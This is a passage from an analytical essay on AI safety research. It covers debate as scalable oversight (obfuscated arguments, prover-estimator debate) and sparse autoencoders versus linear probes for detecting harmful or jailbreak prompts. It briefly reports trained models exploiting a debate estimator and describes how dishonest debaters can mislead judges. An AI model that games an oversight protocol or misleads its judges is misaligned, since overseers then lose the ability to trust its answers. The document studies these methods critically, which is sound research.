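The second failure is more informative than the first because several possible explanations for the first don't apply to it. The judges were better and had more time, and the debaters answered each other. Parrish and colleagues also rated a sample of the arguments themselves, with averages above 7 out of 10, and most of the rebuttals addressed the argument they were attacking. However, the same group ran both experiments with the same kind of questions and reused its first set of arguments, so the second was not an independent attempt.

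Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading-comprehension questions, but left open that it might help elsewhere, such as on highly technical tasks. Bowman added that the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task with so little time and discussion. His wording is more careful, because the study did not test reading comprehension in general.

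### Gains over a one-sided adviser

Later researchers did find gains, some of them on the same stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) found that human judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan et al. (2024) found a similar gain on QuALITY questions with language models as debaters. Both human and model judges benefited, and their accuracy came close to that of judges who could read the story.

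These findings do not contradict the two failures, because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who can already look at the story and the best quotations. Michael, Khan and their colleagues asked whether a judge who cannot read the story does better with two opposing advisers than with one. Debate can outperform a single adviser more easily, because one who argues for a wrong answer can leave the judge worse off than having no adviser. The comparison is still relevant to safety, since people will often have to rely on AI systems for information they cannot look up themselves.

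*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared models trained to win debates with models trained to persuade a judge without an opponent. In one test, both kinds of model gave the judge a single argument for each answer, with no rebuttals, and the judge was more accurate when the models had trained in debates. Single-turn debate had not helped Parrish's judges, but debate training seems to make even single arguments more useful to a judge.

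Bowman continued to work on debate after the negative results. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) presented debates between AI systems with a human moderator as the main line of work, and credited Barnes's 2020 work as one of the sources. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, based partly on the same plan, came out several months after its author wrote most of it, with a warning that some of it was probably out of date.

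### A protocol designed for the obstacle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), a theoretical paper, addresses the obfuscated arguments problem with rules under which an honest debater can always win using a realistic amount of computation. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, which gives up much of the advantage of a short debate.

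*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a different form of debate. A prover, Alice, gives an answer and breaks it down into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true. Alice earns points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

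Bob therefore doesn't need to find the flaw. For the 600-digit number, he can say that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. Suppose the debate ends there and the judge can check the range. Nine times out of ten, it has no factor and she gains 0.1 points. One time out of ten, it has the factor and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find such probabilities with not much more computation than Alice uses, even if her argument is deliberately confusing.

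But Bob can cast the same kind of doubt on an honest argument. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The definition uses a number ρ and requires that, if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. For a proof with a hundred steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100. For the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

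The proof also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly, that the judge is right about the final small claims, and that training brings both systems close to the best strategies. Irving added in a discussion of the work that Bob must have roughly the same knowledge and abilities as Alice, or she could hide things from him.

These conditions are demanding. Suppose ρ is 2, the argument has ten levels, and the developers want a guarantee that at least 95% of the trained system's answers are correct. The theorem then requires that Alice's argument be unstable on no more than about one question in 200,000, and the same limit applies to questions on which she cannot answer all the subclaims. With ten levels, increasing ρ from 2 to 4 also multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by about four million. Training might work under much looser conditions, but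 the theorem does not show that.

Nobody has shown that most important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) say in their post *Prover-Estimator Debate* that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They leave open how often people can find such evidence in practice and whether a judge could tell that it is independent. For instance, ten newspaper reports that all rely on the same witness may look like ten independent pieces of evidence.

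Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the post but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She and Christiano had asked how to tell an honest argument that is long and fragile from a dishonest one that looks the same. The new protocol is safe because it rejects both, so in her view it does not solve their original examples. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, replied that most people familiar with the problem would probably still learn a lot from the result, since many of them may not have known that the dishonest side could be stopped so easily.

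Barnes also found the paper's title a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it. The July 2026 revision still has that title, although the abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

That revision also corrects the earlier version's main theorem, which was wrong because of the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, repaired the proof and became co-authors.

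Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with the protocol on QuALITY questions. They report that it consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, and that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or stopped saying anything informative. They argue that model size is not the only explanation, but their models were small, starting with one of about a billion parameters, and the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training. They tried to meet the stability condition by having a stronger model check each final claim several times, which makes those checks more reliable but does not make the argument above them stable. The attempt was weak, and it is little evidence about whether the protocol would work with capable models.

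### What publication of the problem achieved

By July 2026, about sixty posts and comments on research forums had linked to the 2020 update. Many mention it only in passing, but some come from people who made the problem of obfuscated arguments part of their research plans. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) set out what developers would need to show before relying on debate to make an AI system safe, and listed a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of the missing pieces. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, based one of its research programmes on these gaps.

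Publication probably mattered less for Irving than for others. He had co-written the original proposal, raised the general problem himself and commented on a draft of the update, so he might well have worked on the problem anyway. The benefit is easier to see for Guan and Hou, who were students at Harvard, and for the three theorists who repaired the proof. They could start from a named problem, with examples and a clear account of what a solution would have to do. If the researchers had reported only that dishonest debaters sometimes won, they would have warned others of a possible dead end but given them little to work on.

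### Whether readers over-reacted

Some readers may have taken the update as a reason to give up on debate. In July 2023 one forum user remarked that interest in debate outside OpenAI seemed to have fallen a lot since the update was published. Jan Leike, who was about to co-lead a new alignment team at OpenAI, replied that he did not understand why many people had changed their minds so much because of it. He thought there had never been good reason to expect debate to keep working no matter how capable AI systems became. He also did not expect obfuscated arguments to be a serious obstacle for a while on the tasks he cared about most, such as alignment research.

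Christiano answered the same user and took the problem more seriously. He thought debate was unlikely to keep working indefinitely without major new ideas, in large part because of obfuscated arguments. But he agreed there was little sign of a practical problem with systems only modestly more capable than people. He also doubted that the problem had played a major part in what most researchers chose to work on.

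It is unclear how many people over-reacted, because the evidence for a loss of interest was one reader's impression from public forum posts, and Leike pointed out that most people working on debate at the time rarely posted on those forums. He thought others had held off on debate research because the available models were not yet good enough for much beyond writing critiques.

The update justified giving up hope that debate could verify arguments of any length, and the 2025 protocol does not restore that hope because it accepts only stable arguments. The evidence was far too weak to conclude that debate was useless for the next generation of systems, since it came from human debates about physics, with no count of how often the trick worked. Leike's confidence also had weak support. Irving wrote in 2025 that the experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments,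 so it was little reassurance that nobody had seen the problem in them.

Researchers were still divided in 2026, when *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* appeared within five months of each other. Barnes has argued for a different kind of experiment, in which well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate and must reach the right answer almost every time. She wrote that researchers who look only for a statistically significant gain over a baseline need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

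## SoLU and the first sparse autoencoder reports: an incremental release before a stronger method

In 2022, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, had a method that made neural networks modestly easier to understand, and ideas for a better one. It had to decide whether to release the first method or wait. It published that method in June, along with evidence of a flaw, and a stronger method 15 months later. In between, a team at Conjecture, an AI safety company, released early results on the stronger method before it knew whether the method worked on real language models.

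### Superposition

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron, a small unit that responds strongly to some texts and weakly to others. Many neurons respond to more than one concept, so researchers can't simply read off which concepts the model is using. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

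The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts (called features) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

Two neurons can store three features. The two activations can be drawn as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, and the features A, B and C as three arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other. The reading for a feature is how far the point lies along its arrow. If only A is active, the readings are 1 for A and −½ for B and C, and the network gets the right answer by treating negative readings as zero. If A and B are both active, the readings are ½ for each of them and −1 for C, so the network finds the right features at half their strength. The scheme works well if features are rarely active together, which is plausible for language, since few sentences involve both Korean grammar and DNA sequences.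 But each neuron responds to at least two of the features, so a researcher who examines one neuron at a time sees several features mixed together.

Larger networks have far more room for this. A layer with a thousand neurons has only a thousand directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles and so interfere only slightly.

The research in this section mainly aimed to find units that each mean one thing and together account for what a layer does. Bricken and colleagues explain that people could use such units to watch for a particular feature while a model runs, or to change the model's behaviour predictably by turning a feature up or down.

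### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to build models whose features line up with single neurons. They changed the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output, to

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer. The softmax of each entry is its exponential divided by the sum of all the entries' exponentials, so large entries get most of the weight. A feature on a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), comes out nearly unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and loses three quarters of its strength.

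To test the change, some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each of ten models without knowing which model a neuron came from. The models came in five sizes, with one SoLU model and one ordinary model at each size. For each neuron, the researchers looked at about 20 passages on which it was most active and had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found a rule for about 60% of SoLU neurons, compared with 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 33%. This difference is about five neurons out of 60 and could easily be chance, so the method had no clear benefit at the size that mattered most.

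On its own, SoLU also made models much worse at predicting text, as if they were 30 to 50% smaller. The researchers fixed this by adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales the whole list of outputs to a standard size, after it. With LayerNorm, each model performed like an ordinary one between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and training took less than 1% longer.

The LayerNorm fix also undid part of the method. Softmax divides every neuron's value by the same sum, and LayerNorm cancels any factor that all the neurons share, so the division has no effect on the rest of the model. A feature spread across many neurons can look weak in SoLU's output but return to full strength after LayerNorm. The evaluators had looked only at the output before LayerNorm.

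Elhage and colleagues looked for signs of this. One of them took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right" and sorted about a thousand examples of its activity, before and after LayerNorm. Weak activations after LayerNorm were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The check was informal, and the researcher knew which examples were which, but the pattern is what one would expect if other features were passing through the neuron at low strength.

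SoLU was therefore a partial result. It raised the share of neurons that people could quickly explain, but it may have made some features harder to find. The researchers said so in the introduction and warned that looking only at SoLU's output could give a false sense of understanding everything. They still considered it an improvement because it let them study parts of a model where they had previously made almost no progress. They found a neuron for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

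They also said that other researchers had privately told them of similar trouble with ordinary neurons, and that they were including these accounts because negative results often go unpublished.

After publication, Anthropic added a note to the paper saying that it had become more pessimistic about the measure. The measure relied on the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, and further experiments suggested that these were a poor guide to what the neuron's weaker activations mean. Anthropic concluded that the measure was probably not a good way to choose between model designs. This affects the paper's main result, the rise from 35% to 60%, which was a gain on that measure.

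### How a sparse autoencoder works

Instead of changing the model, researchers can train a second network to separate the features of an existing one. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x, turns it into a longer list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Df + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E and D are tables of weights, a and b are fixed offsets, and training adjusts all four. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises the average of

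‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first part is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second, called the L1 penalty, grows with the strength of each active feature, and λ sets its weight. If λ is too low, the network uses many features at once, and they may not mean anything. If it is too high, the network leaves out features that the model uses. Researchers also fix the length of each column of D at 1, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by using long columns and tiny strengths.

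In general, 512 activations are not enough to determine 4,096 strengths, because many combinations of strengths would give the same activations. Recovering the strengths becomes possible if only a few are above zero, and the penalty pushes the network towards such solutions.

As a side effect, the penalty tends to make the autoencoder underestimate how active a feature is, even when it has found the right one. A reader of Conjecture's work later illustrated this with a one-feature example. If the feature's true strength is 2 and the loss is (2 − f)² + f, the loss is lowest at f = 1.5.

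### The interim report

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge released Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* as an interim research report. They built artificial activations from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and trained the autoencoder only on these activations. To score it, they matched each true feature with the learned feature that pointed in the most similar direction and averaged the similarities. When λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty, was in the right range, the autoencoder recovered nearly all the features, even with up to eight times as many units as it needed. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought the autoencoder might reconstruct the activations well but find the wrong features.

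The true features of a real language model aren't known, so the researchers looked for indirect signs of success that they could first check on the artificial data, such as whether autoencoders of different sizes learned the same features. On a 31-million-parameter language model, these tests gave results so different from those on the artificial data that the researchers couldn't tell whether they had found the model's features. They suggested several explanations, including too little training, autoencoders that were too small, and the possibility that real models don't have consistent features at all.

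They published anyway, so that others could start using the method and tell them what was wrong with it. They left out the code to save time, so others had to write their own. A public version of the artificial-data experiment appeared about six months later.

The request for criticism at least partly worked. One reader noticed that larger autoencoders needed a higher λ, which he could explain only if the researchers had divided the penalty by the number of units. They had done so, and defended it as a practical choice. In a later review of the post, Sharkey called the choice "pretty silly" because it had made the right settings unnecessarily hard to find. He credited Logan Smith, who worked on one of the follow-up papers, with identifying the problem.

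Sharkey also regretted publishing a number. The report had mentioned "very weak, tentative evidence" that a small model held more than 100,000 features, in which case extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them. He felt that many people had read too much into this despite the qualifications, and thought he could have avoided the problem by leaving out the figure or all of the language model results. I think leaving out those results would have been worse for anyone who then assumed that the success on artificial data carried over to language models.

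In a small follow-up, *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2023) reported work from January and February on a much smaller language model, where the results looked much more like the artificial case. They posted the slides in April and explained that they had not had much time for the project.

### What the 2023 papers took from earlier work

Two papers then applied sparse autoencoders to language models with much clearer success. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) first appeared in September 2023, with Sharkey as a co-author and supervisor. The team had a language model write explanations of the features and scored how well each explanation predicted a feature's activity. On average, the features scored higher than neurons and higher than the units that other methods had found. Huben and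 colleagues concluded that a scalable method could resolve superposition, which was a strong claim given that their evidence came from small models.

Anthropic's paper followed in October. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, and focused on one with 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature was active. No single neuron corresponded to this feature. A researcher scored a sample of neurons and features for interpretability, without knowing which were which. The median score, out of 14, was 0 for neurons and 12 for features.

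The features captured only part of the layer's activity. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit for predicting text. An autoencoder with 131,072 features raised this to 94.5%, but left far more features to interpret.

The paper shows what Anthropic had learned from SoLU. The researchers scored features at every level of activity because they considered their earlier work's reliance on the strongest responses a weakness. They also knew some of the features they should find. The base64 feature had turned up as a neuron in SoLU models, and it appeared so reliably that they used its presence to check whether an autoencoder was working. But these lessons passed between Anthropic's own projects, so the company would have had them without publishing anything.

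The interim report is better evidence that publication helped other people. Cunningham, Smith and Huben replicated parts of it, then wrote the September paper with Sharkey. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team for focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. However, an Anthropic researcher had replied to the interim report that the company was already working on something very similar, so Anthropic would probably have reached its results without the report.

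Sharkey estimated that the post had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. He was judging his own work, and the range is wide enough to include almost no effect. Still, attempts to quantify the value of an early release are rare, and his estimate seems reasonable given the contents of the two papers.

### The designs that Anthropic abandoned

After SoLU, Anthropic kept trying to build models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues write that they spent a significant amount of time on this before concluding that the approach could not work. They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

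They explain why with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together. The correct next word is different for each feature. If the neuron responds only to feature A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours a neuron that responds to two features.

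With four neurons instead of one, the model could give each feature its own neuron and make no errors. The argument therefore depends on language models having more features than neurons, which Anthropic believes but has not proved. The paper also describes the experiments only briefly, without figures, so other researchers cannot easily judge how thorough they were. But it does explain the failure, and it credits Brian Chen with running the experiments and finding the counterexample.

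It is unclear how long Anthropic knew about this before October 2023. In December 2022, the Conjecture team wrote that building models without superposition looked "increasingly attractive" because sparse autoencoders might prove too expensive. Anyone who took up that suggestion in 2023 could have spent months on an approach that Anthropic was abandoning. A one-paragraph note explaining the counterexample might have spared them the work.

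### Release now or wait

Suppose a team has a modest method and plans to spend T months on a stronger one, with a chance p of success. If it waits and the stronger method fails, it will publish the modest one at that point. Let b be the amount of work that the modest method saves other people each month, c the cost of writing it up, and m the work that others lose by building on it when a better method is about to replace it. The gain from releasing now is then

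bT − p(c + m).

Other people get the benefit bT whether or not the stronger method works. The drawbacks of an early release matter only if it does. If it fails, the team has to write up the modest method anyway, and there is no stronger method to make other people's work on it obsolete.

Suppose the wait is nine months, about the time between the interim report and the September paper, and the stronger method has a 50% chance of succeeding. The modest method saves other teams 2 researcher-months of work per month, the write-up takes 3, and others lose 8 by building on the weaker method. Releasing now then gains 9 × 2 − 0.5 × (3 + 8) = 12.5 researcher-months. The table shows how far each number would have to change, with the others fixed, before waiting became the better choice.

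| Quantity | Assumed value | Waiting is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Work saved for others per month | 2 researcher-months | below 0.6 |
| Length of the wait | 9 months | below 2.75 |
| Chance of the stronger method | 50% | never, even at 100% |
| Cost of the write-up | 3 researcher-months | above 28 |
| Work others lose on the weaker method | 8 researcher-months | above 33 |

A team is most likely to argue about the chance of success, but it doesn't affect the decision here. The last number is the most likely to reverse the decision. If 20 researchers each spend two months on extensions that the stronger method makes worthless, they lose 40 researcher-months, and releasing now becomes a net loss of 3.5. This could easily happen with a method that scores well on a popular measure. Sparse autoencoders attracted far more work than that before Google DeepMind reported disappointing results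 with them in 2025.

The team can reduce this loss by describing the method's weaknesses prominently, as Elhage and colleagues did for SoLU. Readers who learn from the introduction that features may be hidden in the weak activations are less likely to spend a year building on the assumption that none are there. Such a warning takes almost no time to write, although Sharkey's experience with the 100,000 features suggests that some readers will ignore it.

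The formula leaves out the effect of an early release on the stronger method. Suppose the stronger method would save others 10 researcher-months per month. Getting it a month sooner would then save 8 more researcher-months, the difference between the two methods, or 4 after allowing for the 50% chance of success. Sharkey's range of 0.1 to 4 months would add 0.4 to 16 researcher-months. But if a team of three stops for a month to write up the modest method, it delays the stronger one by a month and loses an expected 4 researcher-months. This favours short, unpolished reports such as Conjecture's over full papers.

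Teams also don't always publish the modest method when the stronger one fails, since they may lose interest or move to another project. If the method would have stayed useful for another year, the gain from releasing it now rises from 12.5 to 23 researcher-months. But a short wait can be worthwhile if it will probably show that the gain isn't real, as happened with Google DeepMind's steering vectors for Gemini.

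### The pressure to publish first

The calculation adds up benefits and drawbacks for everyone, but a team also has to consider whether a rival will publish first. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models this as a race. Each researcher gets an idea at a time the others can't observe, then chooses how long to develop it. A more developed idea is worth more, but only to the researcher who publishes first.

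In a simplified version of the model, the value of the work grows with the square root of the time spent on it, and there is a constant risk h per month that a rival publishes first. The expected value is √t · e^(−ht), which is highest at t = 1/(2h). If the risk is 5% a month, the researcher should publish after 10 months, and if it is 10%, after 5 months. Doubling the risk halves the development time and lowers the value of the work by 29%. In the full model, the risk depends on how long rivals choose to wait, so when one researcher hurries, the others have a reason to hurry too. Bobtcheff and her co-authors also find that researchers who get ideas faster than their rivals let those ideas mature for longer.

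In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) found this pattern in structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database that includes objective measures of each structure's quality. Structures that looked more important in advance attracted more competition, and scientists completed them faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition was at least part of the cause.

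An interim report partly avoids the dilemma because researchers can publish an idea and then keep working on it. Anthropic credited Sharkey and his co-authors for an approach they had not yet gotten to work on a language model. In the economists' model, publication ends the development of an idea, so a researcher can't claim priority early and improve the work later.

Early release is riskier in interpretability than in structural biology because poor quality is harder to see. A biologist can look up the resolution of a protein structure and decide how much to trust it. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a comparable measure of quality for sparse autoencoders and found nothing satisfactory, so they relied on several indirect measures and their own judgement of whether the features made sense.

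## Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders, 2025

After the two papers of autumn 2023, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became one of the most popular subjects in interpretability research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on them. In 2025 it tried them on a practical task and found that a far simpler method did better. The team announced this result along with its decision to give SAE research a lower priority, though it based that decision on much more than the experiment.

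### Why the team wanted a practical test

In an earlier progress update, the Google DeepMind team's main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them. The team judged its designs mainly by two proxy metrics: how accurately an SAE could reconstruct a model's activations, and how few units it used to do so. New designs gave smaller errors for the same number of units. But the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a retrospective from late 2025, that it had not known how to interpret these gains. A perfect reconstruction would be excellent, but nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error made possible, or how small the error needed to be. The team also could not check the units against the model's true features, because nobody knows what those are.

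Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who ran the 2025 project, reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with ambitious tasks such as detecting deception, they should already make possible something that is hard to do without them. The researchers wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability, and was one where SAEs might do better than other methods. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to a chatbot.

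The standard tool for such a task is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

A high score means the prompt is probably harmful. Training sets the weights from labelled examples. Researchers call such a probe dense because it can use every activation. A sparse probe instead uses the few SAE units whose strengths differ most between harmful and harmless prompts. If it uses only one unit, it simply checks whether that unit's strength exceeds a threshold.

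The team hoped that sparse probes would outperform dense linear probes on prompts unlike those in the training data. It did not expect them to do so on similar prompts, because a dense probe learns from the labelled examples, while an SAE learns its units without labels. A probe can pick up accidental patterns that hold only in its training data, and a dense probe has thousands of weights that can fit them. The team thought that a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts, such as danger or violence, would be more likely to rely on the right ones.

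### What the experiment found

Smith and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model with nine billion parameters. They took harmful and harmless requests from two public datasets. To make both kinds harder to recognise, they added jailbreaks, texts designed to get round a model's refusals, to some harmful requests and made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. The out-of-distribution test used another 3,850 examples from other datasets, including jailbreaks and harmless rewrites absent from the probes' training data.

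The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The dense linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and over 0.999 out of distribution.

No single SAE unit could properly separate even the training prompts. Probes on about 20 units could, and they also did well on new prompts of the same kind. But they did distinctly worse than the dense probe out of distribution, where the team had expected them to do better.

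The researchers also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes could use everything in the reconstruction, so any loss of accuracy had to come from information the SAE had left out.

| Loss compared with a probe on the original activations | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
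| SAE with extra training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible on familiar prompts. On out-of-distribution prompts, a loss of 0.048 means the probe puts about 5 in 100 pairs of prompts in the wrong order, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 for the dense probe on the original activations. Someone who tested the SAE only on familiar data would have concluded that it kept almost everything relevant.

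The SAEs might have failed because their training data contained no responses written by the chatbot, so the researchers trained new SAEs on real chats and trained the old ones further on the same chats. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, and the extra training closed only about half the gap between sparse and dense probes. Redwood's researchers could only suggest that better training choices might have made their classifier succeed. The DeepMind team tried the most obvious improvement and measured how much it helped, which makes its negative result better evidence against the method. However, the team tested only one task on one model, and suspected that its measurements were too noisy to show small differences between ways of training.

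The linear probes worked well, which was itself a useful finding because they need little enough compute to monitor a chatbot's prompts as it runs. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

### What the team could still use

SAEs did help the team find faults in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best units for telling the two datasets apart seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that the harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. A probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the methods.

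The comparison put SAEs at a slight disadvantage, because the linear probe was trained on data that an SAE had helped to clean. Without the cleaning, the probe might have picked up on the question marks and done worse on new kinds of prompt. Smith and colleagues pointed this out, but thought they could probably have found the same faults in other ways given more time.

The update, a collection of short notes that the team did not consider suitable for a paper, also described a new way of training SAEs. Some units are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads, and people often can't tell what these units mean. The penalty the team normally used counts how many units are active, so on average it depends only on the sum of the units' frequencies. Two units that are each active on 10% of tokens incur the same penalty as one at 1% and another at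 19%. The new penalty adds up, over all units,

ω(1 + ω/ω₀),

where ω is how often a unit is active and ω₀ sets the point at which high frequencies become expensive. If ω₀ is 10%, the even pair has a penalty of 0.40 and the uneven pair 0.56, so training avoids very frequent units.

The new penalty largely eliminated such units, with only slightly worse reconstruction. But the researchers wrote that they were unsure whether this was an improvement. They had not tried the new SAEs on practical tasks, the frequent units might be meaningful, and the penalty might only split one obscure unit into several less frequent ones. When a reader raised similar doubts, one of the researchers agreed and replied that they would probably have checked the idea further if they had been continuing with SAEs, but thought it better to release it than not.

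*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes a later collection of SAEs from the same team that uses a modified version of the penalty. The team also trained its chat SAEs as the update had recommended, by starting from ordinary SAEs and continuing on real chats. The notes were therefore useful to the team itself, and other researchers could have used them several months before the collection came out.

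### A broader test with the same outcome

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They concentrated on conditions in which a dense probe should perform poorly: few training examples, many more examples of one answer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differed in kind from the training data.

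Their main procedure imitates a practitioner's choice of classifier. For each task, the researchers trained five kinds of ordinary classifier, picked the one with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates, which should have raised the test score if SAEs were useful. With plenty of data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The test score didn't rise when examples were scarce or the answers were unbalanced either. Validation scores would have been a poor guide when labels were wrong or the test data was of a different kind, so in those cases the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with a linear one and found that the SAE probe had no advantage.

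One SAE unit that appeared to represent the idea of a living room had learned only the English phrase. It recognised sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that their results were now "substantially more negative" than the early results they had posted a few months before. They had repeatedly found promising gains that disappeared when they looked harder for a good baseline, which discouraged them because they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines.

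Some of the early gains came from choosing the best method by its score on the test data. If ten SAE probes and one ordinary probe are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, an SAE probe will have the highest score ten times out of eleven. When the researchers chose by validation score instead, as a practitioner would, they could no longer reliably identify when an SAE was better.

Letting the SAE probe read the whole text instead of only the last token also raised the share of tasks on which it beat the baselines, from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines were still reading only the last token. When the researchers added a simple baseline probe that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. An Anthropic team had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that a weak baseline might explain it, but they could not check the Anthropic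 team's dataset, which also differed from their own.

They had also thought that only SAEs could reveal faults in a dataset. By examining one SAE unit, they noticed that AI-written texts in a dataset tended to end with a full stop and human-written ones with a space. At Nanda's suggestion, they ran an ordinary linear probe over a large collection of text and found that it, too, responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE had made the fault easier to find because tools for examining its units already existed. SAEs kept a smaller advantage on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, many of which were mislabelled. A single SAE unit classified the mislabelled sentences correctly more often than the linear probe did.

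Between the first post and the paper, a few months of work on baselines, with the same basic method, turned a mixed result into a negative one. This shows a risk of publishing early, which teams can reduce by saying how hard they tried to find a strong baseline.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs seemed slightly better for probing, but the difference was not statistically significant. SAEs had improved on the field's usual measures over that period, with no clear gain on this practical task.

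When they wrote, they knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help on a practical task, surprisingly few for such a popular method. At least one relevant finding had received little attention. A commenter on the DeepMind update recalled that in 2023 he and his colleagues had found that linear probes were very good classifiers, though they mostly picked up accidental patterns, and that even simpler methods worked well. The results had appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, and he thought they should perhaps have been a separate paper. Kantamneni and colleagues published their results at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, so a negative result about a popular method can pass peer review.

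### From the experiment to the decision

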